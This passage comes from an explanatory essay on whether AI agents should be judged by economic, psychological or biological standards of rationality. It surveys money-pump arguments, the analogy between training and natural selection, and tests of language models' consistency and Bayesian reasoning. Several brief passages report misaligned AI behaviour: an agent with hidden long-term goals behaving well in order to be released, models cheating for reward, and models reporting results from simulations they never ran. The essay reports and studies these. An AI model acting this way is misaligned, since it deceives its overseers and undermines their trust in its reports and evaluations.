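Bales finds a gap at each step of the argument from exploitation. Nobody has found a money pump that exploits agents who violate continuity, one of the four conditions. Such an agent might pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some disaster, and the same to avoid a 0.1% risk or any smaller one. These payments may be unwise, but they are not a sure loss, because the agent gets a lower risk in return. Completeness is also disputed. Elliott Thornley argues that no money pump shows that artificial agents will have complete preferences, while Bales suspects that one does.

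Even where a money pump exists, making an agent immune to it may not be worthwhile. Suppose brokers turn up in one session in 1,000 and take £3 from the purchasing agent each time. The average loss is 0.3p per session. If checking trades for consistency costs 1p of computing per session, the agent does better by remaining exploitable. Bales adds that a perfectly consistent agent can still fall for a fraud or lose money to someone who understands the market better, so developers may have more useful things to improve. Company boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet companies survive fierce competition.

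An AI that designs its own successor may even have a reason to pass on cyclic preferences. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a consistent successor must lack at least one of these preferences. If it lacks the third, it might pay to get A instead of C, which its designer would regard as paying for something worse.

Bales's last objection is that saying an agent maximises expected utility predicts nothing unless we know something about its utility function. We can always assign a utility of 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. If utilities can depend on whole histories of action, a program that only switches a light on and off maximises a utility function that counts the switches. So consistency alone doesn't imply that an agent will seek money or power. For example, a trading program could rank every history that includes an illegal trade below every history that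 doesn't, and rank the legal ones by profit. Its choices would be consistent, but it would still pass up any profit from an illegal trade.

Bales defends a weaker conclusion, that pressure against exploitation should make AI systems more like expected-utility maximisers than they would otherwise be, especially in common situations and where someone is likely to exploit them. Predicting what they will do also requires evidence about what they value, which might come from studying current training methods. He recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, such as game theory.

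Approximate consistency may be enough for prediction. Iwanir and colleagues' roundworms were mostly predictable despite their cycle. Inconsistency can be a matter of degree. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares a predictor's current probabilities with those it expects to have, on average, after learning more. The two should be equal. If they differ by at most D for any event, a trader can inflict a sure loss of at most D/(1 + D) of the predictor's wealth. For example, if a weather program gives rain a 50% chance today but expects tomorrow's forecast to average 60%, D is 0.1 and the maximum sure loss is about 9%. D measures consistency, not accuracy, so a program with a D of zero can still be wrong about the weather.

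### How training differs from natural selection

The comparison between training and selection has a mathematical basis. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes both in the same form. The main part of each change is the slope of performance multiplied by a factor that determines how far each trait or parameter moves. In a standard equation for evolution, which *Direct From Darwin* (2026) describes as "literally gradient ascent", that factor is heritable variation. If a trait has a heritable variance of 0.04 and the slope of log fitness is 0.5, the average rises by 0.02 per generation. Without heritable variation, the average doesn't change. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would affect the score, then adjusts all the parameters together. Frank calls his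 law a mathematical structure and not an empirical hypothesis, so it can't show which findings about animals apply to trained agents.

One large difference between training and natural selection is that developers can reward whatever they like, while natural selection rewards reproduction. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to the domestication of dogs, in which breeders decided which dogs reproduced and made many breeds docile. They use this comparison against Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will make AI selfish, but they agree that AI systems that copied themselves and competed without human control would be dangerous. The essay *selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* adds that developers, like breeders, also choose the environment. Because developers choose what to reward, results that depend on reproduction, such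 as the prediction that organisms weight relatives by relatedness, don't carry over to training.

The result about proxies also applies to artificial agents. Levine notes that agents trained by reinforcement learning often do not adopt reward as their goal, especially when conditions change after training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains this by treating training as selection among patterns inside the network. Training strengthens whatever led to rewarded behaviour, which may be a desire for reward, a long-term goal that reward serves, or a patchwork of narrow habits. All three can earn the same score. With a patchwork, an agent could follow one ranking when writing code and another when chatting, and nothing in training would push it to reconcile them if no task involved both.

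Natural selection and training also change different things. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, a supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out that natural selection had to build the human brain from a genome of about 750 megabytes, while gradient descent adjusts billions or trillions of parameters directly. They suggest that some people care about honesty for its own sake partly because a genome has no room for a complete guide to lying. A network has room for far more special cases, which would also weaken the pressure towards a single ranking of options. But general patterns apply to more tasks, so training reinforces them more often. *The behavioral selection model* therefore predicts that narrow habits will lose influence when training is varied enough.

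Training may also be more like an animal's learning than like evolution. In an answer to the question *natural selection vs gradient descent*, Steven Byrnes describes evolution as mostly designing an algorithm that learns within a lifetime. Midler and Vazquez (2026) similarly treat evolution as setting a network's starting point for learning. They contrast this with genetic algorithms, which copy the best networks in a population with random changes to their parameters. On this view, gradient descent resembles an animal's learning, and the developers' choice of network and reward resembles evolution. Singh and colleagues' simulations had this structure, with an outer search over rewards and an inner learner.

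Gradient descent doesn't depend on lucky mutations, so the finding that most good mutations die out by chance doesn't apply to it. But reinforcement learning has a related limit, because it can only reward behaviour that the agent tries. *The behavioral selection model* suggests that many current models finish training without learning to cheat in certain ways that would have raised their reward, because they never tried them.

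Training also usually improves one network instead of changing the mix of types in a population. Results about mixed populations, such as hawks and doves, therefore don't apply directly when a network trains alone on fixed tasks, but they become relevant again if agents train against each other. Heredity is also less strict in AI development. Boudry and Friederich note that developers borrow ideas from rival systems and sometimes redesign systems from scratch, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents. Harris (2026) models a possible later stage in which AI systems design their own descendants and humans influence the outcome by allocating computing power. Variation in this model is strongly directed, unlike random mutation.

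### Where the nesting birds reappear

Evolution favoured caution and random choice under shared risk because each generation's success multiplied the last. Reinforcement learning normally adds up or averages rewards over many attempts, so luck averages out as it does with separate risks. An agent trained on the valley and plateau problem and rewarded for the number of young would learn to choose the valley every time, as long as sun remained three times as likely as rain. Developers who want a cautious agent have to design the reward to favour caution.

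Language models are an exception. Developers first train them to predict the next word or word fragment. Levine describes the quantity they minimise as average surprise, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what came next. Suppose that "Tomorrow will be" continues with "sunny" 75% of the time and "rainy" 25%. The best prediction gives those probabilities, and a model that picks words at random according to its predictions will write "sunny" three times out of four.

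Nesting in the valley 75% of the time is the solution to the same equation, because the birds' long-run growth rate is also an average logarithm. The logarithm came from shared risk for the birds, but it comes from the developers' choice of score for the language model. We therefore can't conclude from a model's probability matching that it evolved under anything like shared risk, or that it would still match probabilities after being rewarded for correct answers.

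### Limits on computation and changes after training

The energy a brain uses limits how far selection improves it. A network of fixed size is instead limited in how many steps it can perform in sequence, which Yudkowsky and Soares estimate is at most about 500 for each word or word fragment that the language model Llama 3.1 405B produces. Using all of them doesn't lower the model's score unless developers penalize computation. Bounded optimality applies to both brains and networks, since the question is still which program does best on the available machine, but a network's bound may be a hard limit, while an animal's is a trade-off between better decisions and energy.

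Full consistency can exceed such limits. Suppose a program gives an 80% chance to each of three statements: Ann is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cleo, and Cleo is taller than Ann. Any two can be true together, so checking each pair finds nothing wrong, but the three can't all be true. If the program pays 80p for a £1 bet on each, it spends £2.40 and gets back at most £2. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) proposes training language models to avoid this kind of sure loss. Checking small groups of statements is manageable, but checking all of them together is much harder. The paper predicts that a model trained this way will become consistent on new examples of the patterns it trained on, but not on more complex ones.

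Of all the evolutionary results, mismatch carries over most directly to artificial agents. Like the jewel beetles that courted bottles, an agent can fail when it meets something absent from its training. Developers, unlike evolution, can look for such failures before release and train the agent again. This adds another round of selection, which favours whatever passes the tests. *The behavioral selection model* warns that an agent with other long-term goals might behave well in order to be released. Boudry and Friederich reply that such deception presupposes the selfishness that Hendrycks's argument was meant to explain.

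### Judging an artificial agent

These differences make it risky to call an artificial agent irrational from its choices alone. Suppose developers train a delivery program in a simulator that works like the forager's habitat, with jobs in place of foods and pounds in place of energy. Job A pays £6 and takes four minutes, B pays £4 and takes two, and C pays £3 and takes one. The jobs on offer indicate what other work is available, so the program learns to choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Its choices between jobs are inconsistent by the economic standard, but they are the best possible by the nearest equivalent of the biological standard, which is average earnings in the simulator.

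Suppose the company then uses the program in a city where C jobs are always available, even when an offer lists only A and B. The program loses £4 each time it takes A over B, because A pays £6 in four minutes, while B followed by two C jobs would pay £10 in the same time. Training the program to rank the jobs consistently would remove the cycle but might not stop the losses. The ranking A, B, C is consistent, but it would still lose money in the city, where C is the best job and A the worst. Besides the cycle, the developers need to know that the simulator differed from the city, and whether the program can remember earlier jobs. If it can't, it can't learn the difference for itself, and they will have to retrain it or give it a memory. If it can remember them and still doesn't adapt, the problem lies in how it learns.

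## How rational are language models, and by which standard?

Language models are easier to test than starlings, because a researcher can ask the same question thousands of times without hunger affecting the answers. The results depend on the standard she applies, the model, the wording of the question, and whether the model reasons step by step, writing out intermediate text before it answers.

### Do their choices fit together?

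One test of consistency looks at what a shopper buys as prices change. Suppose a shopping program has £12 to spend on bread and coffee each day:

| Day | Price of a loaf | Price of a coffee | What it buys for £12 | Cost of the other day's purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £1 | £2 | 2 loaves, 5 coffees | £9 |
| Tuesday | £2 | £1 | 5 loaves, 2 coffees | £9 |

On Monday the program could have bought Tuesday's basket and kept £3, so its choice reveals that it prefers Monday's basket. On Tuesday its choice reveals the opposite. If more bread and coffee are always better, no utility function fits both choices. The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that run through a longer chain of purchases. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that purchases satisfy GARP if and only if a buyer maximizing some utility function that increases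 with quantity could have made them.

Afriat's efficiency index measures how serious a contradiction is. It treats choosing one basket over another as evidence of preference only if the rejected basket would have cost no more than a fraction e of the budget. The index is the highest e at which no contradictions remain, so a fully consistent shopper scores 1. Both rejected baskets here cost 9/12 of the budget, so the index is 0.75. If the basket rejected on Tuesday had cost £11.40, the index would be 0.95, because dropping just one of the two comparisons removes the contradiction.

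*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, averaged above 0.997 on choices about risk, delay, food and sharing with others. People scored lower in comparable experiments. But the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so there were few chances for choices to contradict each other. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) analyses a harder test, in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three goods. Only 20 satisfied GARP throughout, and the average index was 0.870.

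Andrews also cites Wen's 2025 finding that models comply with GARP substantially less when told to answer as, for example, an economist or a biotechnology expert. Schuck-Paim's starlings looked inconsistent because their hunger differed between tests. If a model keeps the same persona throughout a test, no similar change can explain its inconsistency, so the persona may make the choices themselves less stable.

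Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions on several families of models:

- **Completeness:** They asked each question twice with the options in opposite orders, such as $100 today or $105 tomorrow, and counted a changed answer as a violation.
- **Transitivity:** They offered three options in pairs and looked for cycles.
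- **Continuity:** They offered $20 for certain or a lottery between $30 and $10, and raised the chance of $30 from 0% to 100% in steps of five points. A consistent model should switch to the lottery once and not switch back.
- **Independence:** They mixed the same third lottery into both options and checked whether the preference reversed.

Models that reasoned step by step complied more often than those that did not, across families and sizes. The results on continuity and independence are weaker evidence of a model's own preferences, because the researchers told it to maximise its money in those tests. A model could pass by following that instruction correctly.

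Without that instruction, the small model Qwen3-4B still chose almost exactly by expected value when it reasoned and was given the odds. But it avoided gambles with unknown odds, and it priced objects lower when selling than when buying, the reverse of the usual human pattern. When the researchers told it to act afraid, it almost never gambled.

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments described by their average return and its standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, to exclude reasoning. All of them favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk. The share of scored sets of three in which a model's choices were transitive ranged from 86% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) to 100% (four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4.6 Sonnet).

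The models did worse on the strict version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. On a scale where 1 means that adding a third option left the odds between the other two unchanged, scores ranged from 0.12 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored about 0.5. A single comparison gets that score if the odds change threefold, for example from choosing A half the time to choosing it three-quarters of the time. When both answer letters stood for the same investment, most of the models strongly favoured one letter. That preference can decide a choice between nearly equal options.

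All twelve models were risk-averse. Buchanan and Foster fitted each one with the formula

value = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the average return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and a higher β means more caution. They estimated a β of 0.007 for GPT-4o and 0.004 for GPT-4o mini. Suppose one investment returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 11% with a standard deviation of 30. GPT-4o values them at 5.0 and 3.9, so it should prefer the first, while GPT-4o mini values them at 5.5 and 6.9 and should prefer the second. A customer who lets a model invest for her therefore gets its attitude to risk unless she specifies her own. The researchers could also install a chosen attitude by training Llama 3.1 8B further.

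### Do larger models have more coherent values?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a set of 500, which included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the right to own property. In the largest models, preferences were cyclic in fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Utility functions also fitted the choices of larger models better, and the value these models put on a lottery was closer to its expected utility. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

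Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (*Incoherent Values?*, 2026) doubt that this shows coherent values. They took 100 outcomes from the same collection and used seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A model should pick a more attractive version over a given alternative at least as often as it picks a less attractive one. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

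| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model in the table except GLM-4.5 Hybrid. Size did not reliably predict performance, since GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full-sized GPT-5.4. When asked to compare versions directly, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 picked the better one at least 98% of the time.

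This test is strict because the researchers asked for each comparison 20 times, and a single changed answer can make a series of seven versions fail. It is also lenient, because a model that rejects all seven versions passes without responding to the improvements at all. Opus 4.6's choices changed unusually little between the worst version and the best, which may have helped its score.

The two sets of results are probably compatible. Outcomes picked at random usually differ a lot in how attractive they are, so a model can rank them without cycles. Neighbouring versions of one outcome differ much less, so reversals are more likely.

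### Training for consistency

Andrews proposes using such tests to train models as well as to evaluate them. A computer would generate many shopping problems with different prices, and training would penalise the model by 1 minus its efficiency index. Nobody would have to decide which purchases were right, because by Afriat's theorem any purchases that satisfy GARP fit some utility function. In the bread and coffee example the penalty is 0.25, and the model could avoid it by changing what it buys on either day. Andrews describes similar penalties for probability judgements that allow a sure loss, and for investments that no combination of beliefs and utilities could explain. He would keep the model's persona fixed within each batch of questions, because different personas may have different beliefs.

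The index can equal 1 despite a violation if a rejected basket costs exactly the whole budget. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random makes such ties practically impossible. Aguiar and Kashaev have other objections: the penalty might disrupt the rest of training, someone has to decide how strong to make it, and there is evidence that the index depends heavily on how an experiment is designed.

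Andrews warns that a coherent objective can still be a terrible one. A program that spends a hospital's entire budget on printer ink every month, whatever the prices, satisfies GARP, so its penalty would be zero. Developers would still need other ways to judge what it buys.

### Do they reason well?

The psychological standard concerns how a model reaches its answer, and its written reasoning is only partial evidence of that. In one of Tak and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-4B had to choose between $20 and $30. It wrote at length about whether an AI can have preferences or receive money, concluded that it should answer "Indifferent", and then chose the $30. An economist would find nothing wrong with this choice, but it doesn't follow from the written reasoning.

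Most tests instead check whether a model's judgements obey probability theory. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites a 2023 finding that GPT-3 made the usual mistake about Linda the bank teller, and a 2026 study in which GPT-5 made this kind of mistake in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. The Linda problem is so well known that it probably appears many times in models' training text, so new problems make a better test.

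In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether a bettor could use the answers to guarantee a profit. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, a guaranteed profit was possible in more than half of the cases in most of the tests. Within a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of beliefs that carries over between conversations.

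They also tested Bayesian updating with invented proteins, which no model could have read about. Each model received the starting probabilities of eight types of protein, a full description of six experiments, and then the results one by one. Without reasoning, all five models tested ended up giving the correct protein a probability more than 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian experimenter did. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal experimenter.

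In a harder version, the probabilities had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly when it could only reason in words. Models under this restriction identified the problem, but then approximated too crudely or reported results from simulations they had never run. When Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal. Whether it counted as a good Bayesian reasoner therefore depended on whether it could run code.

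Other tests found limits to these abilities. Jiang and Efroni (2026), in *BayesBench*, tested seven models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The larger models were better at inferring a hidden quantity from evidence, but not reliably better at using that inference to predict what would happen next. In the strategic games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models updated their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires in early rounds, but less well as play went on. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) reports that models departed from the rule even when researchers told them to follow it.

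These errors often differ from human ones. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) covers six biases in seven models. Like people, the models showed anchoring, in which estimates shift towards a number just seen. On four of the other five biases, they leaned the opposite way from people. One of these four was framing, in which two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. If a model overcorrects for framing, the wording still affects its decision, so it isn't reasoning well either.

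The size of a bias can also differ greatly between companies' models. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports on confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for a view one already holds, in models that can search for information. The effect was 42 percentage points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 43.5 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 15 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 showed no detectable effect. Results from one company's models may therefore not apply to language models in general.

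### Do they succeed at their tasks?

The nearest counterpart to biological rationality is how well a model does across a stated set of tasks, which includes using effort where it helps. In Filbry and colleagues' easier protein problems, reasoning models typically found the correct probabilities, then produced thousands of redundant tokens (words or word fragments) rechecking them. This is a fault by the standard of bounded optimality, because it uses computing time without improving the answer.

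Reasoning can also be well worth the extra computation. Filbry and colleagues had models play 20 Questions, in which a player tries to identify an animal by asking yes-or-no questions. Without reasoning, the weaker models ended up giving almost no probability to the right animal. Reasoning brought each of the three models that could use it substantially closer to an ideal Bayesian player.

How successful a model looks also depends on the scoring. In the protein problems, newer models that answered without reasoning often identified the most likely protein but gave it too high or too low a probability. They would score well on their choice of protein but worse on the probability they gave it.

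The analogy between a model's score and an animal's fitness fails because people choose what counts as success for a model. Two companies can score the same behaviour differently, while the number of an animal's surviving offspring doesn't depend on who counts them. A high score also doesn't by itself produce more copies of a model. A company may withdraw a better model and run millions of copies of a mediocre one because it is cheap.

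Mazeika and colleagues tried a measure closer to biology. They described outcomes in which AI systems more or less similar to the model would be copied, and gave each outcome a fitness score by multiplying relatedness by reproductive benefit. The models' utilities were moderately correlated with these scores, with correlations above 50% for some models. The calculation resembles inclusive fitness, but it measures whether a model's stated preferences favour copies of itself, not whether its behaviour produces any. Behaviour can produce descendants without any wish for them, as a jewel beetle's presumably does.

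### Which model of the agent should a researcher use?

Expected utility predicts choices well when the options are clearly described and the probabilities are known. Buchanan and Foster's formula explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly seven models favoured one investment over another, even though these models didn't reason before answering. A researcher still has to estimate each model's utility function and check that it holds under other prompts and personas. Expected utility is also a useful benchmark for a model that gives financial advice, once the customer has said how much risk she accepts.

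Bounded optimality is more useful to a designer who has to decide how much computation to pay for. If a correct answer is worth £1 and step-by-step reasoning costs 5p per question, reasoning that raises accuracy from 70% to 90% is worth using, because it gains 20p per question on average. Reasoning that raises accuracy from 98% to 99% gains only 1p, which is less than it costs. The best program therefore reasons only about hard questions, provided that it can recognise them cheaply. Bounded optimality is a poor way to predict the behaviour of existing models, which often keep checking answers they already have right.

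Researchers can often predict an existing model's mistakes better by describing the rule it seems to follow than by assigning it a utility function. For example, the rule "picks the first option when the two are nearly equal" predicts errors that a utility function for investments would miss. Such a rule may apply to only one model, so researchers need to retest it on each new version.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who try to recover people's objectives from their behaviour, with reinforcement learning researchers, who usually take the objective as given and look for the best way to act. An AI system that has to infer what people want, such as a personal assistant, needs to do both for people who make mistakes.

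Suppose the assistant thinks Ann is equally likely to prefer soup or salad, and she then orders salad three days in a row. If it assumes that she orders what she prefers 90% of the time, the odds that she prefers salad are 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1. But if she was in a hurry and ordered what she preferred only 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a 77% chance. The assistant should therefore still ask her before it orders salad for the month.

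Random mistakes average out as the assistant sees more choices, but systematic ones do not. Suppose Ann orders from a list of 40 dishes and reads only the first three. If she orders the same dish 100 times, an assistant that treats her as a maximiser will conclude that she prefers it to the other 39, when she has compared it with only two. More orders from the same list can't show whether she considered all 40 dishes or only three. The assistant would have to rearrange the list or ask her how she chooses.

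Assuming people are consistent can still help predict their choices. Aguiar and Kashaev further trained Chronos-2, a forecasting model from Amazon, on 40,000 simulated consumers who all satisfied GARP. It then predicted the choices of the 154 real people, most of whom did not satisfy GARP, with 31% less error one choice ahead and 17% to 18% less over the next 5 to 15 choices. But a model could predict Ann's order perfectly, by naming the same dish every day, without identifying what she wants. An assistant that took into account how she reads the list would show her some of the other 37 dishes.
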